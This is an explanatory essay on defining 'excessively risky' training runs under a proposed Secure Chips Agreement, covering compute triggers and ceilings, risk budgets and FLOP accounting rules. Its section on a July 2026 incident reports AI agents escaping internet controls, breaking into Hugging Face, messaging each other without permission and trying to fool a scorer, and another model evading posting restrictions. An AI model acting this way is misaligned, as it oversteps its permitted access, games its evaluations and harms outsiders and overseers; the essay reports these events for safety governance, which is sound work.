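# Defining "excessively risky" AI training runs in an international agreement on advanced chips

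## What is the proposed agreement, and what does its ban leave undefined?

The Secure Chips Agreement is a proposed international treaty on the specialised computer chips that companies use to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Haydn Belfield (2024) proposed it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* as one of four institutions for governing advanced AI. No such agreement is in force. Under the proposal, which is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that follow common safety rules for AI could import the best chips. Members would also accept a ban on using those chips for "excessively risky" training runs, but Belfield gives no test for which runs those are.

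### Training runs and the chips they need

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A training run is one continuous effort to produce or improve a model by adjusting its parameters. Developers begin with pre-training, in which software repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets slightly better at predicting a very large body of text, images or other data. All later training is called post-training. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

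The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of basic arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations or FLOP. This figure counts total operations, not operations per second. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times more. He thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030. One NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 of these chips would take about a month to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

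State-of-the-art AI chips are the latest generations of data-centre chips made for training and running large models. Belfield uses the term for the chips that the United States has tried to keep from China since October 2022, and he sets no performance figure of his own. He and his co-authors estimated that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

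Although the worry is about software, chips are easier to regulate because they are physical, scarce and expensive. Anyone who holds a finished model can copy it in an afternoon and send it across a border unnoticed. The 2030-scale run that Belfield describes would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100) and 5 gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses, so it would be hard to hide. Few companies can make the chips. Each of the goods watched by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that controls nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A stockpile doesn't help for long, because each generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive.

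It is harder to predict how long this control will last. Belfield judged in 2024 that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still thought in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that the US will license for them, because they were trying to build their own chips. That is a problem for a Secure Chips Agreement, which offers access to chips as its reward, because a state that no longer wants the chips has less reason to accept the conditions.

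### How the agreement would work

The nuclear order combines an agency and a treaty that support each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, writes safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed about a decade later, and its Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside those safeguards.

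Belfield's proposal copies both parts, with an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would develop safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and spread access to the technology's benefits. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. They would also have to bring their domestic rules into line and track their chips. An excluded state could join later by complying. Part of the aim is to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers by not regulating them, as tax havens attract money.

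He concedes that the regime would reward smuggling and home-grown chip industries, that it would divide the world into haves and have-nots as the NPT did, and that China might see it as another hostile act. On the last point, he argued that the export controls of the time shut China out entirely, whereas the agreement offered a way back in. Licensed H200 sales have since weakened that contrast. In any case, he expected the agency to begin as a body of US allies, without China. A ban among allies can be less exact than one that includes rivals, because allies can leave more to trust and consultation.

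The arrangements actually made so far are much looser. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. The one-page accord sets out what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. A former US government negotiator dismissed this wording as unfalsifiable in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones limits what they may train. In September the United States also agreed with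 China on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent also described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military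 SI*. When NBC asked Trump what guardrails on a "minimal basis" meant, he said that he and Xi had not got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

### The wording of the ban

Belfield describes a treaty that bars members from using their own state-of-the-art chips for "excessively risky AI training runs". This ban appears in the caption of a table listing the agreement's four phases, but nearly everything else he writes about the agreement concerns exports. The phases are a chip registry, a chain of custody with audits, security features on the chips, and finally the withholding of chips from states outside the agency. None of the phases includes deciding which training runs are banned.

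The export rule governs what a member sells abroad, while the ban on runs governs what it does at home. The NPT contains both kinds of promise. Article III restricts exports, and in Article II the non-nuclear members undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, which physicists and inspectors can recognise. Belfield works out the counterpart to Article III in some detail. His counterpart to Article II names a ban on "excessively risky" training runs but does not define them, and such a run is harder to recognise than a bomb.

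He uses almost the same phrase when discussing domestic law, where the goal is for the government to be confident that nobody is developing or deploying "excessively risky frontier AI systems". ("Frontier" here means the largest models yet trained, which may also threaten national security.) There the phrase describes AI systems, while in the agreement it describes training runs. This difference matters because a model might be safe enough to train in a well-guarded laboratory but far too dangerous to release. Banning the training run would then forbid too much, unless the treaty's drafters believe that the model will eventually be stolen or carelessly released.

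### What can be reconstructed

Belfield's section on domestic regulation comes closest to a rule. A company planning a run above roughly 10^26 FLOP would notify its government beforehand. He treats that figure as an emerging standard, although the EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. In time, the company would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The case would cover the capabilities and risks the company expects, its protection against theft and its plans for testing. Independent assessors would comment on the case or do the assessment themselves. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator cannot be sure that the risks are low enough, the run should not go ahead.

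Applied to the treaty, this would make a run "excessively risky" if it exceeds about 10^26 FLOP and its developer fails to satisfy the regulator. I think most lawyers would call that a fair reading, but Belfield never states it.

 It also makes the number 10^26 a trigger and leaves the prohibiting to the regulator.

### Triggers and ceilings

A trigger is a threshold above which someone must report, assess or approve a run, while a ceiling is one above which the run is forbidden, whatever an assessment finds. Belfield's figure is a trigger. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, includes a ceiling. People who argue about whether some number of FLOP is "too low" are often arguing about different things, because the same number can be sensible as one and absurd as the other.

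Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company plans a harmless run just above it. If the threshold only triggers regulatory review, the company loses some weeks to paperwork. If it is a ceiling, the company can't train the model, and the people who would have benefited from it lose out too. A trigger can therefore be set low and tolerate many false alarms, while a ceiling has to track actual danger much more closely. Belfield also wants his threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of systems. That is a reasonable way to limit the regulator's workload when the threshold is a trigger, but a ceiling that rose for the same reason would permit larger runs every year without anyone having shown that they were safe.

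Rivals can check a ceiling much more easily than a trigger, because an inspector only has to establish how much computing a run used. With a trigger, the other side must also believe that the assessment was honest, even though the assessor may be a government that badly wants the model.

### The assumption underneath

Either kind of threshold, if set in FLOP, makes sense only while more computing brings more capability. Belfield says his key assumption is that models will keep improving reliably as developers train them with more computing and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. He grants that a threshold based on capabilities or risks would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen it or used it to do harm.

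Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if scaling laws broke down, if developers could not concentrate enough electricity in one place, if algorithms improved significantly, or if distributed training advanced. If scaling laws broke down, the largest runs would no longer be the ones to worry about. Better algorithms would let a developer reach a dangerous capability below the threshold, without having to tell anyone. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, would make a run of the same size much harder to spot. The agreement would itself encourage work on better algorithms, since Belfield lists low-compute algorithmic progress among the ways people would try to get around chip controls.

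### What is still missing

Even if the assumption holds, the reconstructed rule doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. "Low enough" could mean a one-in-a-million chance of a mass-casualty attack or a one-in-a-hundred chance, and Belfield leaves that choice, the hardest part of the definition, to later negotiators. He expects states to settle risk thresholds through the AI summits and eventually the agency, and he cites the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments said they planned to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe.

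The treatment of doubtful cases is a bigger gap, because Belfield's two formulations suggest opposite outcomes. Suppose competent assessors put the chance that a planned run causes catastrophe somewhere between one in a million and one in fifty, and no further study will narrow the range before the run is due to start. The domestic rule would stop the run, since nobody can assure the regulator that the risk is low. But the run may well proceed under the caption's wording, because nobody has shown that the risk is excessive. Such wide uncertainty is likely to be common with new and larger models. The treaty's drafters would have to say which side carries the burden of proof, and that choice could matter more than the numerical risk threshold.

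The proposal also leaves unclear who decides whether a run is excessively risky. In the domestic scheme, the national regulator decides. It knows the company best but may also want it to win. Belfield would have the International AI Agency shape the safeguards and help monitor compliance, but does not give it a veto over individual runs. The participating states can reassess a country that has come into compliance, which suggests that the chip exporters would have the final say over access. The proposal does not specify whose judgement would prevail if a regulator in one member state approved a run that the agency's experts thought reckless.

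## What would make a training run excessively risky?

Training only changes a list of numbers, so something else has to happen before a run hurts anyone. Depending on what that is, a treaty might need to ban the run itself, or it could instead impose a less burdensome ban on a later step.

### From a run to harm

The most familiar danger is misuse after release. A company sells access to a model or publishes its weights (parameters), and a criminal uses it to attack a power grid or a terrorist uses it to design a pathogen. A ban on release would prevent this just as effectively as a ban on training, and would still let the developer study the model and use it for harmless work. Misuse after release is therefore not enough reason for the Secure Chips Agreement to mention training runs.

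Theft complicates this because a ban on release doesn't stop thieves. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably keep out cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out the best state hackers requires a higher level still. If a laboratory can't do that, training a model may amount to giving it to a rival, and in a treaty between rivals the most likely thief could be another member.

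People could also lose control of a model, meaning that it acts against their wishes and they can't stop it. This could begin during training, because in reinforcement learning the model already takes actions when it practises running code and using software tools. A ban on release would reduce the number of places where this could happen, but it could still happen in the laboratory.

A company might also use its model to speed up AI research, by having it write code, run experiments and help to train a more dangerous successor. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of the three areas of capability that OpenAI tracks most closely, along with biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A ban on release would not prevent this research, because a company can do it without releasing the model. A ban on internal use would prevent it and would be narrower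 than a ban on the training run, but outsiders would find it much harder to see what a company does with a model on its own computers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. "Before release" therefore covers two different stages, research and internal deployment. A treaty could forbid any of the three. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates models that are dangerous to release from models that are dangerous to develop. When a model's capabilities reach the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A ban on training runs makes the most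 sense for models that are dangerous to develop.

### The July 2026 incident

Until recently, harm during training or testing was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got around controls meant to cut them off from the internet, obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, so a ban on release would not have prevented it.

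The behaviour had begun in training. On 12 May an agent (one copy of a model, working on its own task) left a note for other agents during a training run, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that the training had reinforced it. The company thinks this may have contributed to what the model did in July.

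METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on anyway.

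These findings have limits. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing else important was removed without a note. The earlier events in training were outside the scope of METR's review, so the account of them comes only from OpenAI.

The damage was also far short of a catastrophe. The incident shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but not how likely much worse harm is. It also shows that people close to the work can misjudge the risk. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

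A different OpenAI model caused a milder problem during limited internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI told the model to post some results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the results on a public website. Nobody was hurt, but other people had seen the method in the post and used it in their own work after OpenAI took the post down. The company's pre-deployment tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew a similar lesson from the past year, warning in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

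The July break-in happened during an evaluation. Read literally, a ban on excessively risky training runs covers training a model but not the tests its developer runs afterwards. Such a ban could have prevented the break-in only by stopping the earlier training run, which few people thought was dangerous at the time. To cover such cases, treaty drafters would have to extend the rule to testing and internal use.

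Preventing the incident may also not have required banning the run. OpenAI now says that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has cut off whole clusters, added monitoring and at times paused training. If those measures work, a similar run would now be much safer. The incident therefore supports setting conditions on how companies carry out runs at least as strongly as it supports banning them.

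### Computing, capability and risk

The usual terms for such limits come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A risk threshold sets how much risk is acceptable. For example, one might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $10 billion by more than a tenth of a percentage point (the figures are invented). A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do unless extra safeguards are in place, and a compute threshold specifies an amount of training computation.

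These thresholds differ in how directly they track harm. Anyone planning a run can forecast fairly well how much computing it will use, but that total is a poor guide to who might get hurt. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm, but developers can usually test for them only once at least part of the model exists. Even then, two equally capable models can carry very different risks, depending on who has access to them, how many people want to misuse them and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold accounts for all of these factors, so it is the best option in principle, but it is also the hardest to apply.

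Koessler and colleagues would therefore use each kind of threshold for a different purpose. Compute thresholds would identify the runs that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds would determine when a developer has to add safeguards or pause. Risk estimates would help regulators set the capability thresholds. A regulator would first decide how much risk it tolerates, then work out how a capability could lead to harm, and finally look for the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues thought that companies in 2024 mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster, and not how likely it was to cause one. That can make a threshold too strict, because a model that could help a terrorist is much less dangerous if no terrorist can get access to it.

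They insist that compute alone should not determine whether a risky activity goes ahead. This counts against a FLOP ceiling, though less so if compute predicts danger well. But they wrote for companies and national regulators, who can look inside the lab. States that distrust one another may have to settle for a worse measure that they can verify.

### A worked risk budget

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation guidance that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A similar limit on training runs would have to account for several runs taking place each year.

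Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members of an agreement expect 20 frontier runs a year and will tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance per year that these runs cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10,000 people. Dividing the tolerated yearly probability (R) by the number of runs (n) gives each run an equal share, R/n, of one in 200,000. If every run stays within its share, the total risk stays within the limit even if all the runs share a hidden flaw, because the chance that at least one run causes a catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

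If developers start 40 runs instead of 20, each run's share of the year's risk budget falls to one in 400,000, although no single run has become more dangerous. A fixed limit per run would therefore not cap the total risk unless the treaty also capped the number of runs or lowered the limit as that number grew. If one of 20 runs had a one-in-20,000 chance of catastrophe, it would use half the budget and leave the other 19 with about one in 380,000 each. Someone would have to decide whose run deserved the larger share, which would probably be contentious if half the runs were American and half Chinese.

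The members would also have to decide which harms count against a run. If release needs a separate approval, a run's share has to cover only what can go wrong before then, such as theft or a break-in during testing. If release needs no separate approval, the share has to cover misuse for as long as anyone has the model. A 12-month limit would suit companies' yearly planning, Koessler and colleagues observe, but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

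American regulators once divided the risk budget for rocket launches by type of harm. They set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which simplified licensing and left the total about the same. A combined limit for AI runs would let a developer with excellent protection against theft accept somewhat more risk elsewhere. Separate limits would prevent that trade, and they might suit a treaty better if members care more about some dangers than others.

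The total of one in 10,000 is lenient compared with the limits in other industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million down to one in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. Even the loosest of these limits, divided among 20 runs, would allow each run only a one in 20 million chance. Some regulators are even stricter about larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule, for example, requires an accident that is ten times as deadly to be a hundred times less likely. No developer could show today that a frontier run meets such a standard, so a treaty that copied these limits would in practice forbid every run for which a catastrophe was a serious possibility.

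### What "excessively" adds

Any large run carries some risk, so "excessively" implies a comparison, and one possible comparison is with the run's benefit. A run that might produce a cure for a common cancer could justify a higher chance of disaster than one that would produce a slightly better advertising tool. Maritime regulators have calculated how much benefit is needed to outweigh each expected death, using a ratio from aviation and measuring benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many gains, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never appear in revenue. The comparison is also harder to make between states, because one country may receive most of the benefit while the harm could fall anywhere.

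A training run's risk can also be excessive compared with the risk that would remain under better safeguards. Many industries set two limits on risk. An activity above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever its safeguards cost. Between the two limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth, a rule known as "as low as reasonably practicable". Critics say the rule is vague and can stifle innovation. Applied to AI, it would make some runs excessively risky because their danger was needless, as when a company connects a powerful model to the internet during training even though the run would work nearly as well without a connection.

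The same training run can be excessively risky in one laboratory and acceptable in another, even if the code, data and number of FLOP are identical, because the risk also depends on whether the laboratory trains on an isolated cluster, monitors its agents and guards the weights well. A treaty therefore can't list the forbidden runs in advance by their technical features alone. It also needs a way to judge the laboratory, or else a limit low enough to be safe even in the worst-run laboratory, which would forbid a lot of work that careful companies could do safely.

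The hardest comparison is with what other developers will do. If a rival is about to train a similar model anyway, stopping one run may remove little of the danger. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to measure the extra risk that a new model adds, and to state it in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they warn that if every company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the background risk, each can justify behaving recklessly on the ground that the others will. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise.

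Members of an international agreement should judge each run as if the other members were keeping their promises. Otherwise, any government could approve its own run by claiming that it expects others to cheat, an excuse the agreement exists partly to remove. This assumption does not extend to developers outside the agreement, whose plans would still affect how much a ban could achieve.

### What governments agreed at Seoul

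Governments came closest to a shared definition at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", according to the ministerial statement quoted by Koessler and colleagues. Sixteen companies also promised at the summit to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

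The ministers' wording concerns the danger before any safeguards. A threshold of that kind identifies which models need safeguards, but it doesn't specify how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. A ban on "excessively" risky runs has to set that limit. The companies' promise comes closer to doing so, but "adequately" doesn't specify the limit either. The companies also set these thresholds themselves and can change them.

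The follow-up came mostly from companies. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after the summit, and new laws increasingly build on them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The European Union's AI Act, which binds 27 states, requires measures against the risks of the most powerful models to account for both severity and probability. This matches the definition of risk given above, but the Act sets no figure for how much risk is acceptable. The American and Chinese statements of autumn 2026 contain no published threshold either. In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

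### Can anyone estimate the probability?

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the risk of a run, which there are good reasons to doubt. Aviation regulators have records of many flights, but AI has had few incidents and no catastrophes. Assessors therefore have to rely on risk models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare disasters and no use for dangers that nobody has thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society. Each new generation of models may also behave in new ways, so a good record with the last one is only limited evidence that the next will be safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cites the growing complexity of models as a reason why safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those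 in aviation or nuclear power.

A sceptic can go further and argue that a numerical threshold would do harm. If a run may proceed only when its estimated risk is below one in 200,000, the developer has an incentive to produce an estimate of one in 300,000, and with so little data nobody can prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues concede that companies could exploit the uncertainty in this way. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different parts of the risk. One person might estimate how much a model helps someone to obtain a pathogen and another how much it helps them to release it, so that neither controls the overall estimate. These measures make deliberate distortion harder, but they don't supply the missing data.

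They answer the deeper doubt by arguing that somebody already makes the choice without stating it. Suppose that a run promises benefits worth $50 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion (both figures are invented). A government that weighs the two is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below one in 1,000 if it approves the run, and above that if it refuses, even if it never names a probability.

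This reply is right about the decision, but it doesn't improve the estimate. The government in the example reveals only the highest probability at which its choice would make sense, and it may not know whether the true probability is higher or lower. Even if some level of risk has to be tolerated, there is room to doubt that anyone can tell which runs exceed it.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. American nuclear regulators use their numerical safety goals in a similar way, to help judge whether power plants need new general requirements. A treaty could likewise state the risk its members will tolerate and use that figure to set tests and required safeguards. A developer's own risk estimate would then not decide whether its training run could go ahead.

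## How would the computing in a training run be counted?

A limit in FLOP needs a counting rule, because the same project can total 9 × 10^24 FLOP or almost 6 × 10^25 depending on what the treaty's drafters include. Calculating the FLOP for a single, simple run is easy and fairly uncontroversial. The disagreements are about how to count everything else a developer does to improve the model.

### Two ways to count a simple run

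The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act, give two formulas. One starts from the model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the software runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

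FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

At 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, FLOP.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need 2.25 million seconds, or about 26 days, to complete the same run.

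A developer can use the model formula before training starts. An outsider who doesn't know the model's design may have only the hardware formula, and utilisation is its weakest part. Researchers at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) calculate that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is right only if the chips run at peak speed the whole time. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would take five years.

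The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. A run declared at 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25. This does little harm when the threshold is a trigger, because a company near the threshold can report its run. If the threshold were a ceiling, two rival governments could disagree in good faith about whether the same run was legal.

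### Where the formulas go wrong

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, meaning those that process a given token, because the rest do no arithmetic for it. For example, training a model that has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion for each token takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 15 trillion tokens. Using the total number of parameters would give 9 × 10^25, ten times too much. The European Commission defines the formula's parameter count as total parameters, but it offers the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every token uses every parameter. The formula ignores the computing needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which is minor for short texts but grows as they get longer.

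The two formulas can also disagree even when no one makes a mistake. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations instead of 9 × 10^24. The European Commission doesn't require developers to count this recomputation. An inspector with only the chips' activity records would probably count it and conclude that the developer had understated its run by a quarter.

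### What else belongs in the total

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the computing used in pre-training. The European Commission's general rule is to count all the computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose the broadest count of the three. They would include all the computing the developer uses to develop the finished system, except computing used to create free public resources or only to reduce risks to society.

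The table applies these rules to an invented project built around the run above. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Activity | Heim and Koessler | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Practice text written by a larger model | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
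| Training that larger model | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Abandoned experiments | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recomputation to save memory | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 13.6 | 57.6 |

The EU's threshold is 10^25, or 10 in these units, so whether the project crosses it depends on the counting rule. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the computing in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold that triggers reporting, since at that rate of growth the gap between the lowest and highest totals changes the date on which a developer has to start reporting by about 16 months. If the threshold were a ceiling on computing, the same gap could determine whether the project is legal.

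**Reinforcement learning.** Reinforcement learning takes computing both to generate the model's attempts and to update the model afterwards. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. In the example, the model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 10^24 FLOP, and then trains on 1 trillion of them, which takes another 6 × 10^23. Pre-training and the updates together take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Including the attempts raises the total to 1.06 × 10^25, which is above it.

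The European Commission doesn't name these attempts, but its general rule appears to cover them. The Commission lets developers leave out the computing used to train a separate model that does the scoring. Heim and Koessler would have left out all post-training, partly because so many people fine-tune models (train them further on a smaller, specialised set of data) that regulators could never keep remeasuring them. They also noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computing as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of for a large model. This second reason weakens as developers put more of their computing into reinforcement learning. If a developer used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, counting only pre-training would miss half the total.

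**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated. In the example, a model with 300 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth as part of its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating all of the text takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, of which the kept tenth accounts for 3 × 10^23. The European Commission counts the full amount, because the developer could not have picked out the best samples without generating the others.

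If the text is publicly accessible, however, the Commission doesn't count the computing used to generate it, since such text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer could therefore remove 3 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing the text. Casper and colleagues would also exempt free public resources, but suggest regulators might still count any that the developer itself released in roughly the six months before the project began.

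Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, called the teacher. The teacher's training is by far the largest item in the table, and Casper and colleagues think a standard that omits it may be close to useless. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft guidelines because they counted the teacher's training, but the final version leaves it out.

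Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and similar reuse can cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by up to a factor of ten. They suggest regulating the new model whenever its teacher model was above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made this way.

There are reasonable arguments against counting the teacher's training in full. If ten small models learn from the same teacher, the regulator counts that training ten times, and even a simple model for sorting email could exceed the threshold. Leaving the teacher out also matters less under a ceiling than under a trigger, because training a teacher above the ceiling would itself be illegal. It would still matter for teachers trained in countries outside the treaty and for those trained before it took effect, many of which already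 exist.

The project includes ten abandoned trial runs of 10^23 FLOP each, none of which contributes parameters or data to the final model. The European Commission does not count experiments that help only by teaching the staff something. Casper and colleagues object that developers could shrink their totals by omitting large parts of the work, but accept that basic research is a grey area. For a ceiling, the Commission's rule seems better, because a failed trial adds no training to the final model. Each trial would still have to stay below the ceiling on its own.

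The European Commission would leave safety testing out of the count, as would Casper and colleagues. A treaty should do the same, because otherwise developers might test less to stay below a ceiling. The two differ over safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer can show that it doesn't also make the model more capable. The Commission counts any computing that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, whatever its purpose.

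When a developer fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computing to the original total. If a different company does the fine-tuning, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so on this test neither company would have to report the model. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, and it can also designate a model as risky on its own initiative, so the rules could still cover such a model.

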